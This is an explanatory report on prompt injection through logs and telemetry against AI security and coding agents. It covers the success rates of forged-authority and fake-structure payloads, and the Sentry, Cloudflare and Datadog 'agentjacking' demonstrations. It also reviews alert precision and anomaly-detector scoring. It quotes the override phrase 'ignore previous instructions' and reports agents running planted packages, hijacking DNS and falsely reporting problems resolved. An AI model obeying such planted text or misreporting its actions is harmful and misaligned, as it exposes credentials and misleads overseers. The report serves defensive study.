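Many assistants in security teams label log entries, summarise them or recommend a response, but can't run commands. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (May 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on all three tasks, using synthetic logs of attacks such as password guessing and attempts to insert database commands through a web form. Each rate below comes from 120 malicious entries, with no defence in place.

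| Planted text | Labelled the attack benign | Summary hid or played down the attack | Recommended no action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct override ("ignore previous instructions") | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| Forged authority (a note claiming to come from the security team) | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Forged structure (a fake end-of-log marker, then a verdict) | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Text made to look encoded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

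The most effective attack depends on the task. A false note from a colleague worked best when the model had to choose a label, and a fake verdict worked best when it had to write a summary. Testing the summariser only with forged authority would have shown a success rate of 49%, although the fake verdict reached 96%.

A summary can fail without containing a false label, because its main job is to select what to report. When a model labels a log entry "benign" or "malicious", anyone who knows the truth can check the label. But a summary of 600 password guesses could accurately say that the shop handled 600 login requests between two and three o'clock, and leave out the attack. *Poisoning the Watchtower* counts a summary as a success for the attacker if it accepts the planted instruction, omits the attack or reaches a harmless verdict that the log contradicts. Forged structure succeeded 96%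 of the time by that measure and 0% of the time by the narrower measure of an explicit benign label, so a monitor that searched summaries for false labels would have caught almost none of these failures.

The 0% may be too low, because the study's own example of a successful attack is a summary stating that the entry "has been classified as benign", which most readers would call a false label. The exact split between false statements and omissions therefore depends on how the researchers detected labels. The 96% looks more reliable. The same kind of log with encoded-looking text in it produced no failed summaries, so the forged structure must account for nearly all of the failures, rather than a tendency of GPT-4o mini to summarize these logs vaguely.

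Whether direct overrides work depends on the model. Before testing GPT-4o mini, the researchers built a simulated analyst from earlier published results. The simulation predicted that overrides would get 92% of attacks labelled benign, but the figure for GPT-4o mini was 0%. Direct overrides still work on small open models. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, giving them a network problem, a choice of tools, and a log, alert, ticket or chat message containing planted text. With no defence, the models chose an unsafe action in 67.5% of cases when the text openly told them to ignore policy or make a change at once, and in 97.5% when it claimed a manager's approval, an emergency or a vendor's authority.

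### Whether the text reaches the model

All of these tests put the planted text in the model's input or in a record it would open. In practice, a large system produces far more logs than a model can read, and many assistants first search for the entries most relevant to the analyst's question. In Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, five small open models summarised logs retrieved by such a search. The planted text, hidden in a User-Agent field, was meant to get the attacker's email address into the summary as a contact for the investigation.

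Across 2,250 runs, the attack succeeded 16.1% of the time, but this average combines very different conditions. With one planted entry in a collection of ten log entries, it succeeded in 60.4% of runs. With one planted entry among 50 or 100, it never succeeded. The search never retrieved the planted entry from the collection of 100, so the models never received it, while in the collection of 50 the search retrieved it every time and the models still didn't follow it. A published rate of 0% can therefore mean either that a model received the planted text and didn't follow it or that the model never received it.

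Planting more copies of the text did not reliably help the attacker. With ten entries, attacks using several copies succeeded in only 13.6% of runs, although the search found the copies every time. The Emerging Evaluations Project suggests that the models may have treated repeated text as noise. A busy log isn't a dependable defence, because an analyst who filters for suspicious events creates the kind of small batch in which the attack worked best.

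An attacker can also spread a payload over several entries. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, as part of a framework called LogInject. Its benchmark has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 are adversarial. The attacker aims either to hide their activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. The planted text stays in storage until an analyst asks a question that retrieves it. Across three production models with no defence, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, with a maximum of 88.2%.

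Payloads split across entries succeeded 76.4% of the time, about seven percentage points below that average. Attackers split payloads to get past filters that check one entry at a time, since each fragment can look harmless by itself. A language model reads the entries together and can join the fragments, but only if it receives all the necessary ones. In a system that retrieves only a few entries for each question, a split payload would probably succeed less than 76.4% of the time.

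### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The studies gave models different tasks and counted different things, so comparing their results does not establish that network analysis is riskier than debugging, or that one vendor's model is safer than another's.

| Study | The model's task | What counts as success for the attacker | Rate with no defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Investigate a live test system | The agent recommends the attacker's fix | 90% |
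| *LogJack* | Debug from cloud records, with command tools | The first dangerous command is an exact copy | 0% to 86.2% |
| *Poisoning the Watchtower* | Label, summarise or recommend | The output hides or dismisses the attack | 0% to 96% |
| Karanjai and colleagues | Answer analysts' questions about logs | The attacker achieves one of four goals | 83.4% on average |
| Shayoni and colleagues | Choose one tool to use | The chosen action is unsafe | 82.5% |
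| Emerging Evaluations Project | Summarise retrieved logs | The summary gives the attacker's address | 16.1% |

A model's results can depend heavily on the test. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, chose an unsafe action in 58.8% of the attacks that Shayoni and colleagues ran, but averaged 13.8% in tests by the Emerging Evaluations Project. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), a study of how researchers test AI agents, found a rate of 0% in 43 attacks. The previously reported rate was 62.8%, which the study attributes largely to flawed scoring and to payloads that the test software failed to deliver. In the corrected test, Llama reached the planted text in 41 of the 43 attacks and ignored it every time.

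GPT-4o's results show a similar difference between studies. It recommended the attacker's fix in 96% of Pasquini and colleagues' trials and copied the planted command in 52.5% of *LogJack*'s. It may be easier to get a model to recommend a fix than to run one, but the payloads, records and prompts also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to that alone. Comparisons within one study are much more reliable. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 faced the same 32 payloads under the same rules, so Llama does seem more likely to follow planted text.

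Laboratory rates may be higher or lower than the rates in real products. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) compared eight evaluation settings, including 37 real applications, and found the real applications more vulnerable than those that researchers build for tests. It covers language model applications in general, so the finding may not hold for operations agents, because developers often restrict what these agents can do.

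### Newer models

Since these tests, the leading models have become much harder to steer with planted instructions. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. In that report, less than 1% of attacks from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan succeeded against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. People wrote the competition's attacks and aimed them at many kinds of AI agents, so the figure doesn't measure how these models handle logs.

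Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tried a stronger attacker. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent works on a user's task and the attacker tries to get it to make one unrelated, harmless tool call. Sixteen AI agents wrote planted text, tested it, shared notes and tried again, up to 320 times per scenario. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, and the protections outside the model switched off, the attack eventually succeeded in 34 of the 100 scenarios. Against three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the attack succeeded in 99. The scenarios use tools from 53 domains, including log analysis and API monitoring, but the study gives no separate results for those two.

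A model that resists unrelated instructions may still accept a false diagnosis, because the diagnosis looks like part of an operations agent's job. There is a hint of this in the same study, where Gemini 4 Argon was the most successful attacker partly because it was better at making the unwanted tool call look necessary for the user's task.

Canale's November 2026 experiment comes closest to testing a current model on telemetry. Fixed strings such as "ignore previous instructions" never caused Gemini 4 to close an attack. Another attacker wrote cover stories in a field that an intruder would fill in anyway, for example describing the suspicious activity as routine maintenance. On the first attempt, it got Gemini 4 to close 4 of the 24 attacks (17%) that the model had previously kept open. Chance may account for some of the four, since Canale measured a background rate of about 10% for changed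 verdicts.

### What repeated attempts add

Web requests cost almost nothing, so an attacker can keep trying, and a low success rate per attempt may not protect anyone for long. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command in 160 trials. If its true rate were *p* on every trial, the probability of that result would be (1 − *p*)^160. The usual 95% interval includes every value of *p* for which this probability is at least 2.5%, so its upper limit is 2.3%.

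The probability of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If *p* is 2.3%, which is the top of the plausible range rather than an estimate, an attacker has an even chance after 30 attempts and about a 69% chance after 50 (1 − 0.977^50). A model can therefore have a perfect record in 160 trials and still be likely to fail within 50 attempts. The true rate could also be much lower, or zero. At 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is only about 5%.

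The bound assumes that the 160 trials were independent, but they were 32 payloads repeated five times each. GPT-4o's results on two of the payloads, none out of five and five out of five, suggest that repeats of the same payload tend to give the same result. If they always did, Sonnet's results would count as only 32 trials, and the upper bound would rise to 10.9%. The right figure is probably between the original bound and 10.9%. The bound also applies only to payloads like those in the benchmark, and an attacker may write more effective ones.

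Future attempts may not be independent either, which can help the defender. Sending the same text to the same model often gives the same result. When Canale ran Flash-Lite a second time with its random variation turned off, all 169 verdicts were identical. Targets also differ. If half of all agents always accept a certain payload and the other half never do, the success rate is 50% whether the attacker tries once or fifty times. More generally, when the chance of success varies between targets, putting the average chance into the formula overstates how many targets repeated attempts will compromise.

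Canale's results follow this pattern. The attacker saw each verdict and could revise the cover story before trying again.

| Target | After 1 attempt | After 4 attempts | After 8 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flash-Lite, observed | 22% | 37% | 56% |
| Flash-Lite, if attempts were independent | 22% | 63% | 86% |
| Gemini 4, observed | 17% | 17% | not tested |
| Gemini 4, if attempts were independent | 17% | 52% | |

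Against Gemini 4, the three further attempts produced no additional successes. The attacker's story either worked on the first attempt or failed for reasons that rewording didn't fix. The attacker was Flash-Lite, though, and a more capable model might have found other stories.

Attackers that learn from failed attempts can succeed more often than a constant chance per attempt would predict. In the test by Kurakin and colleagues, the attack on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. A constant chance per attempt would have given about 26 within 320. The difference could be luck, but it is what one would expect if the attackers were learning. Their skill mattered more than persistence, since the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, used as the attacker, did not succeed in any scenario within 150 attempts.

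Those attackers received a score after every attempt, so they could tell when they were getting closer. Someone who plants text in a company's logs normally learns nothing from a near miss, though they might see a machine contact their package source if the attack works. They also risk being noticed. In Canale's test, Gemini 4 called the case malicious in 81% of attempts, so at that rate 50 attempts would produce about 40 such verdicts.

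## Has this worked against products in use?

This has worked in tests. In 2026, security researchers got Claude Code, Cursor and other widely used coding agents to run planted commands or make planted changes after reading records from Sentry, Datadog or Cloudflare. In one campaign, the agents belonged to more than 100 real organisations. As of early December 2026, no public report reliably confirms that a criminal has done the same through telemetry.

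Most of this evidence comes from Tenet Security, an Israeli startup that sells protection for AI agents and so benefits from alarming results. Many news stories repeat Tenet's account and figures without independently confirming them.

### Fake errors in Sentry

Sentry, an error tracker, calls its ingest keys Data Source Names, or DSNs. On its documentation page *Data Source Name (DSN)*, Sentry tells customers that these keys are safe to make public because they only let people submit events, not read anything. It acknowledges that anyone can use a key to send "any information they want", but calls such abuse rare.

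That was a reasonable judgement when only people read the reports, because a fake error wasted little more than an engineer's time. If a coding agent reads the errors and can run commands, an attacker with only write access may be able to do serious harm.

*A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (Tenet Security, 2026) describes an attack on coding agents that read errors from Sentry. The attacker copies the Sentry key from a website's source code and uses it to submit one fake error. Sentry's MCP server passes errors to agents as formatted text, and the attacker uses the same formatting to add a section headed "Resolution". The section looks like Sentry's own advice and recommends running a diagnostic package from npm, a public library of JavaScript software. When a developer later asks their agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent reads the fake one, downloads the package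 and runs it with the developer's permissions, which can expose cloud keys and private source code.

This is a false diagnosis like those Pasquini and colleagues describe, but it is easier to deliver because the attacker doesn't have to guess which fields a server will log.

### What the 2,388 and the 85% count

Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose keys would have let an outsider submit fake errors. According to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*, Tenet searched website code, public code repositories and an index of internet-connected machines, and 71 of the organisations had sites among the million most popular. The figure counts exposed keys, not break-ins, and a search like this can't show whether an organisation uses a coding agent, connects it to Sentry or lets it run commands. So the number at risk could be much lower than 2,388, or higher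 if the search missed many keys.

Tenet also tried the attack on real organisations. Its test package checked whether the developer's machine held secrets, measured the size of configuration files that often contain cloud credentials, and sent Tenet a short summary, labelled as a security scan. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that AI assistants at more than 100 organisations ran the package, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion. HEAL Security describes a controlled campaign but doesn't mention whether the organisations had agreed to it. This campaign is the best evidence that the attack works outside a laboratory, because developers were using these agents for their own work.

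The 85% success rate is harder to interpret because accounts of it differ. The Hacker News (2026) says it came from testing the attack on more than 100 organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes it as the rate across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, attributes it to Claude Code alone. None of the three gives the number of trials.

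The 85% probably comes from tests on machines Tenet controlled, rather than from all the fake errors sent to real organisations. Tenet's server received a message whenever the package ran, but it would have received nothing if an agent refused or never opened the fake error, so Tenet would have had to watch the agents to count failures. If the figure does come from such tests, it estimates how often an agent ran the command after reading the fake error, under conditions that Tenet chose.

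### Warnings to the agent, and Sentry's reply

The agents ran the package even when detailed system prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. Tenet's chief executive, Barak Sternberg, told TechSpective (2026) that the agent regards the planted fix as the result of its own investigation, so a warning about outside data never seems to apply. This explanation fits the SocialNet run, in which the agent treated a sentence in a username as its own finding. But an agent that noticed where the text came from and gave the warning too little weight would have behaved the same way.

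In *LogJack*, by contrast, an instruction not to execute fixes almost eliminated copied commands in seven of eight models. Tenet's instruction still allowed the agent to act and asked it to judge which data to distrust, which is harder when the developer has just asked it to fix the errors in that data.

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on June 3, 2026. By Tenet's account, which Callahan summarises, Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry instead added a filter that blocked only the specific text from Tenet's test, so an attacker could presumably get past it by rewording the payload. HEAL Security adds that Sentry said the companies that make the models should address the problem.

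Sentry has a good case on incoming errors, because its keys have to be public and an error message can legitimately contain almost anything. Its case is weaker on the MCP server, because Sentry decides how that server presents an outsider's text to an agent.

### Text from a blocked request

Tenet presented further attacks, which it calls GhostJacking, at the DEF CON security conference on August 9, 2026. One used Cloudflare, a company that sits between websites and their visitors and carries about a fifth of web traffic. Cloudflare's firewall blocks suspicious requests and, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, logs them word for word, so anyone who can get a request blocked can write to the log.

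The attacker puts the payload in the User-Agent header, disguised as a security scanner's finding about the site's DNS records, which determine where a domain's web traffic and email go. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes a demonstration in which a Cursor agent had one connection for reading Cloudflare's data and another for changing settings. The agent read the planted finding and, to fix the supposed problem, changed the DNS records in a way that let the attacker receive the site's traffic and email. According to SecurityWeek, the agent then reports the issue as resolved.

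The firewall blocked the request before it reached the website. But a log of blocked requests contains text from requests flagged as suspicious, so an agent that reviews it will read more hostile text than one that reads ordinary traffic.

Tenet reported a 90% success rate for this attack against Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also found at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare setup that might be vulnerable, including six confirmed members of the Fortune 500. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens with the claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That claim appears to be based on how many of them use the products (42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog), but using a product doesn't show that a company has given an agent the permissions the attack needs.

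### Public keys in Datadog

Datadog's equivalent of Sentry's public key is the client token, which browsers and mobile apps use to send data to Datadog. Datadog says in its documentation that the token is visible to users and that there is "no risk of data loss" because it can only send data. The company recommends replacing tokens regularly to limit other kinds of misuse. Replacing them seems unlikely to stop this attack, because an outsider can read the new token in the same place as the old one.

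Tenet found more than 2,700 of these tokens in web pages and their headers. In its demonstration, the attacker used one to submit a fake urgent alert that recommended a diagnostic command. An engineer asked Claude Code, again on Sonnet 4.6, to check for errors. The agent ran the command and sent secrets and cloud credentials from the engineer's machine to the attacker. The credentials leaked through the agent, so Datadog's statement about the token remains literally true. SC Media and SecurityWeek give no success rate for this attack.

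Infosecurity Magazine reports that Tenet notified Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare in June. SC Media quotes Tenet as saying that everything was "where fixable, fixed before this talk" and that the platforms acknowledge they can't fix the underlying problem on their side. The DEF CON coverage gives the platforms' position only in Tenet's words and quotes no reply from the three companies.

### One agent's finding becomes another's evidence

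The DEF CON version of the Sentry attack passed through two agents. Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, analyses errors. When Cursor requested information through Sentry's MCP server, Seer read the fake error and returned an analysis that included the attacker's fix as Seer's own finding. Cursor accepted the analysis and ran the malicious package. Tenet says Seer can pass the attacker's fix to other coding agents, such as Codex, in the same way.

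The attacker's text becomes more credible when Seer's analysis presents it as a conclusion. Anyone with the key could have written the original error message, but the analysis comes from the company that runs the error tracker. A coding agent with strict instructions to distrust error messages might still trust Seer. An engineer who saw both agents recommend the same fix might take that as confirmation, although both relied on the same fake error.

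An agent's notes on past incidents have the same weakness, since they can keep an outsider's text as if the agent had written it. With Seer, this happens within a single investigation. The coverage shows that the attack can work but gives no success rate, so it's unclear how often Seer would reject a fake error or leave out the planted fix.

### Sonnet 4.6 at 0% and at 90%

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command in *LogJack*'s 160 trials. Tenet's Cloudflare attack succeeded nine times out of ten against the same model, but the two tests differed in almost every other way.

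| | *LogJack* | Tenet's Cloudflare attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted text | 32 payloads, each with a command to run | A fake scanner finding about DNS records |
| Agent | The model with tools for reading records and issuing commands | Claude Code connected to Cloudflare |
| Harmful action | Issuing the planted command | Changing the site's DNS records |
| What counts as success | The first dangerous command is an exact copy | Apparently, the agent makes the attacker's changes |
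| Trials | 160 | Not reported |

*LogJack*'s strict definition of success explains some of the difference, but Sonnet's rate was only 19.4% even under the paper's looser count, which includes any dangerous command. Chance is also a poor explanation, because even if "nine out of ten" means exactly nine successes in ten independent trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%, well above 19.4%.

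The type of harmful action may matter more, because editing a DNS record through Cloudflare's own interface is routine administration, while many of *LogJack*'s commands would look dangerous in any context. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Code on Sonnet 4.6 ran a command in the Datadog demonstration that downloaded and executed the attacker's package, while neither Claude model in *LogJack* ran the attacker's code under any of its prompts.

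The difference in payloads is the most likely explanation. *LogJack* averaged results over 32 fixed payloads, whereas Tenet reported the success rate of one attack it chose to demonstrate. A model that rejects all 32 every time can still accept another payload almost every time, and GPT-4o's results in *LogJack* varied just as sharply between payloads. Tenet also described a way to find such payloads. It had one AI session attack another and learn from each refusal what wording the target would accept, until the target carried out the attack. SecurityWeek's account doesn't connect this method to the Cloudflare result, so the payload with the 90% success rate may have been found another way.

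The public accounts leave out the exact wording of Tenet's payload, Claude Code's instructions, the number of trials and whether a person had to approve the agent's actions. Without those details, nobody outside Tenet can tell how much of the difference comes from the payload and how much from the product. Testing *LogJack*'s payloads in Claude Code, and Tenet's payload in *LogJack*'s test software, would probably answer most of that question.

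The 90% figure, though its basis is uncertain, is the more worrying one for a company deciding whether to connect such an agent to its firewall log, because an attacker needs only one payload that works. If the company uses a commercial agent, the attacker can buy the same product and refine the payload in private before sending it.

### Other products

Not every product followed the planted text. OpenClaw is an AI assistant that connects to a user's email, cloud services and computer, and it can read its own logs to troubleshoot. Kerkhofs (2026) reported in *Log poisoning in AI agents* that anyone who could reach an OpenClaw installation over the internet could write nearly 15 kilobytes of text into those logs through request headers. In a test by Kerkhofs's company, Eye Security, the agent read the planted text, flagged it as a prompt injection and refused to act on it. OpenClaw's maintainers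 fixed the logging before Eye Security published the finding. Kerkhofs doesn't say how many attempts were made, so the refusal doesn't show how OpenClaw would handle a better-crafted injection.

In 2025, researchers at the security company Tenable demonstrated an attack on Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps Google's cloud customers manage their systems. An outsider could put text in the User-Agent header of a request to a customer's service, and the assistant would read that text when someone asked it to explain the log entry. Its answer could then include a link to the attacker's phishing page. Google stopped showing clickable links in log summaries, which prevents one harmful result but does not keep the outsider's text from reaching the model.

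CSO Online's *Zero‑click Grafana AI attack can enable enterprise data exfiltration* (April 2026) reported that the security company Noma Security had used indirect prompt injection to extract private data, including operational logs, through the AI features of Grafana, a program for displaying telemetry on dashboards. Grafana reportedly confirmed the flaw and released a fix, but did not immediately respond to CSO Online's request for comment. Acalvio, another security vendor, suggests that the attack was not a perfect example of a "zero-click" attack, which requires no action from the victim. If a user did have to take part, it would be closer to the Sentry attack, which depends on someone asking the agent for help.

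### The ransomware case was a demonstration

The most dramatic case was a demonstration by the AI security company Straiker on a test system, though it is easy to mistake for a real incident. *Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026), written by a Straiker employee, begins with an online coffee shop going offline at 15:02 and a ransom demand appearing in its place. Arrucha describes limiting the ransomware to one part of the system as "a deliberate lab constraint" and mentions a procedure for resetting everything afterwards.

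Straiker's researchers began their attack on an online shop with a failed login. In the username field, they put a fake health alert in OpenTelemetry's format, with three invented signals that supported each other and a plan for fixing the supposed fault. A site-reliability agent built on Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, read the failed login and followed the plan. It started a container (an isolated package of running software) with enough privileges to break out onto the host machine. The researchers then encrypted the shop's files. The agent tried to restore the site for 20 minutes, but the ransomware undid each repair.

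The setup made the attack much easier than it should be against a well-configured product. The agent could create privileged containers without approval, and no policy in the system blocked them. Its prompt also described the same situation the researchers had planted, a failed login next to a health record showing an unavailable component, and its instructions were to apply the remediation. The demonstration shows how much damage an agent with these permissions can do once it accepts a payload, but gives little evidence of how often an agent would accept one.

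Straiker notified AWS on August 17, a week before publication, and Arrucha reports no reply. AWS may have had little to fix, since Arrucha attributes the problem to the agent's configuration and not to Bedrock or the underlying model.

### Have criminals used it?

The August attacks were also tests. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* states that all of them were run under controlled laboratory conditions. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agentjacking Exploits Sentry Logs to Hijack Claude Code, Cursor, and Codex* does claim real attacks through Sentry, describing "an active exploit campaign" in June 2026. It cites Tenet as the source, but Tenet was running its own tests on real organisations that month, so the page has probably mistaken the research for a criminal campaign. The other coverage of Tenet's work doesn't support the claim.

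The closest thing to a real attack involved bug reports instead of telemetry. On February 27, 2026, an outside account called hackerbot-claw opened two issues in the public code repository of Datadog's monitoring software, where an automated workflow used Claude to sort incoming issues. According to sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026), a summary of Datadog's account, the issues contained prompt injection meant to make the workflow relabel every issue, give the attacker's account a role in the project's file of code owners, and post a story to Slack.

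The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried this through telemetry. In the Sentry attack, a developer's own agent downloads a package from a public library and runs it with the developer's permissions, as it does in ordinary work. Tenet says firewalls and the security software on developers' machines don't block the attack because every step is authorised. A company that lost credentials this way might discover the theft without tracing it to a fake error report.

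## How reliable are alerts and anomaly signals when nobody is attacking?

Alerts are often misleading even without an attacker. Before Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, put an AI agent to work on the alerts from one large system, 80% of them needed no action. When a system has a real fault, agents often misdiagnose it. In a May 2026 benchmark, harmless background disturbances lowered the rate of correct diagnoses for every agent tested.

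### Threshold rules and learned detectors

Many alerts come from threshold rules, which engineers write by hand. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) lists four parts of such a rule: a query that selects the data, a condition such as processor use above 80%, timing settings, and notes for whoever responds. The timing settings control how often the software checks the condition and how long the condition must hold before an alert fires. A rule that waits five minutes ignores brief spikes but reports real outages five minutes late.

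A fixed threshold doesn't adjust for the time of day or the season. If it is low enough to catch a fault at four in the morning, when few people use the site, it may trigger false alerts every evening.

A simple learned anomaly detector predicts each new value from the last few and measures how far off the prediction was. Others compare the latest stretch of a signal with earlier stretches and check whether any match it closely. These detectors give each moment a score, and someone has to decide what score should raise an alert. A lower cut-off catches more incidents but also causes more false alarms.

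Even a perfect detector of unusual behaviour would raise alerts about healthy systems, for example when a discount code causes a rush of logins.

### Precision, recall and rare incidents

*Recall* is the share of real incidents that raise an alert, and *precision* is the share of alerts that point to a real incident. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of agents that sort security alerts, explains that one such number is not enough, because an agent that dismissed every alert would send analysts no work but miss every attack.

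The false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful periods in which an alert goes off anyway. It is easy to assume that a false-alarm rate of 1% means 99% of alerts are real, but precision also depends on how rare incidents are. Suppose a web shop's monitoring divides time into 10,000 windows, 10 of which contain a real incident. The detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, so on average it produces these counts:

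| | Alert | No alert | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real incident | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Nothing wrong | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |

Of about 109 alerts, 9.5 are real, so precision is just under 9%. In general, precision is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the share of windows with an incident (the base rate), *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

If each window lasts a minute, 10,000 windows cover about a week, and this one detector causes 14 false alarms a day. Raising recall to 100% would only raise precision to 9.1%. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%. In a system with ten times as many incidents, the same detector would have a precision of 49%. A vendor therefore can't promise a specific precision without knowing how often the customer's system fails.

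*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, credits Axelsson with formalising this problem for intrusion detection and describes it as a main cause of alert fatigue two decades later. Alert fatigue occurs when people receive so many useless alerts that they stop paying attention.

### What operations teams measure

Some of the most extreme figures come from a real security operations centre, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, according to measurements by Yang and colleagues cited in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026). Only 0.01% of the alerts, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks. In most of the others, the detection rule had still matched correctly, with 27% coming from failed attack attempts and 49% from activity that turned out to have a business reason. An agent that assumes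 something is wrong whenever a rule matches correctly would misread about half of these alerts.

The share of real alerts looks much higher after filtering. *ADR* (2026) describes a deployed system that looks for security problems in a company's use of AI agents and sends alerts to human analysts after two automated stages. The analysts judged 34% of these alerts real and 49% false. The other 17% were accurate but harmless, mostly because the company's own security testers had caused them.

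Alerts in ordinary operations are similarly unreliable. Yu and colleagues collected nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at a large internet company they call Company-X. More than 70% of the systems fired at least 200 alerts a minute on average, or 288,000 a day. Some produced tens of thousands of alerts a day without having any failures. Some thresholds were so low that the alert never stopped, and some scheduled restarts caused a burst of alerts every night. One system had 59,607 alert rules. Engineers across the company had often written separate rules for the same thing.

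Yu and colleagues looked for useless alerts by adding an artificial alert that fires every minute and training a model to recognise real alerts that behave like it. Their filter removed about 95% of alerts. They also used language models to suggest better rules, and engineers accepted 375 of the 1,174 suggestions.

*Bian Que* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares the month before an AI agent took over alerts for Kuaishou's e-commerce search engine with the six months after. The number of alerts fell by 75%, and the share that needed no action fell from 80% to 15%. For every 100 alerts before the change, 20 needed action, while afterwards there were 25 alerts, of which about 21 needed action. Nearly all the alerts that disappeared had therefore been useless, which is the result a good filter should produce. But the paper doesn't report how many real incidents the agent suppressed by mistake,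 so its recall is unknown. The agent also needed feedback from engineers. In a 13-day test without it, the accuracy of the agent's alert analysis fell from about 75% to about 32%, as new kinds of alert appeared that it had no knowledge of. With feedback, accuracy stayed above 80%.

Surveys suggest that Kuaishou's starting point was fairly normal. In one reported by Carrier Management (2026), 77% of on-call teams received at least ten alerts a day, and 57% said that fewer than 30% of their alerts were actionable. In a Grafana Labs survey (2026), 30% of respondents named alert fatigue as an obstacle to faster incident response, making it the most common answer. A survey by the software company Splunk, covered by Computer Weekly, found that 13% of respondents worldwide ignore or suppress alerts. These surveys record people's impressions, and respondents may define "actionable" differently.

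There is less information about missed incidents, because alerts that never fired are hard to count. NeuBird's *2026 State of Production Reliability and AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 operations professionals, and 78% reported at least one incident that customers discovered first because no alert had fired. NeuBird sells AI for this work, and the figure doesn't show how often alerts miss incidents, since a company that missed one incident in 500 would give the same answer as a company that missed half. An operations agent that starts only when an alert fires would have done nothing in any of these cases.

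### Why detectors look better on paper

Published test scores for anomaly detectors are often much higher than you would expect from these figures, partly because of the test data. *PaAno* (2026) describes widely used datasets in which some points labelled as anomalies look exactly like normal ones. Other datasets have only one anomaly per signal, or always have it at the end, so a detector can score well by exploiting the pattern. TSB-AD, a 2024 benchmark, corrected many of these labels and used more realistic anomalies.

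Scoring has been a bigger problem. Anomalies usually last for a while, and a detector that notices an outage halfway through is still useful. In 2018, Xu and colleagues therefore introduced *point adjustment*, a rule that credits a detector with the whole anomaly if it flags any moment of it. Many papers adopted the rule, until Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that it let random guesses score as well as the best published detectors.

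In a made-up example, 1,000 minutes of data contain one 100-minute outage, and a "detector" flags 3% of minutes at random. It flags about 3 minutes of the outage and 27 normal minutes, so its precision is 10% and its recall is 3%. Researchers usually combine the two into a score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high. Here it is 0.05. Point adjustment counts all 100 minutes of the outage as detected if the detector flags any of them. Recall then becomes 100%, precision becomes 79% (100 out of 127), and F1 rises to 0.88. The random detector has about a 95% chance of flagging at least one minute of the outage and triggering this adjustment.

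*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) reports that most scoring methods account poorly for detection delay. Under point adjustment, an alert in the last minute of a two-hour outage gets the same score as one in the first minute.

Researchers have since proposed several replacements. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven of them on scores from detectors with no skill, mainly using a collection of 250 signals. A single random attempt scored at least 90% as high as the best real detector on at most 11% of the signals, so the replacements do fix the original problem. But researchers often run a method many times and report the best result. Under one lenient measure, the best of 41 random attempts nearly matched the best real detector on 98% of the signals. The figure was 60% to 64% for measures based on the ROC curve, which plots recall against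 the false-alarm rate, and 14% or less for nearly all the measures based on precision.

The difference comes from the base rate of anomalies, which affects precision but not recall or the false-alarm rate. A lucky guess can therefore score well on recall and the false-alarm rate. In a typical signal from this collection, anomalies made up 0.34% of the data, so random guessing has a precision of about 0.34% however often someone repeats it. Lyu recommends precision-based measures and asks researchers to disclose how many runs they tried. Lyu's main collection has exactly one anomaly per signal, which is one of the flaws that *PaAno* describes, but the difference between the two kinds of measure largely held on other datasets.

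### Agents in a noisy system

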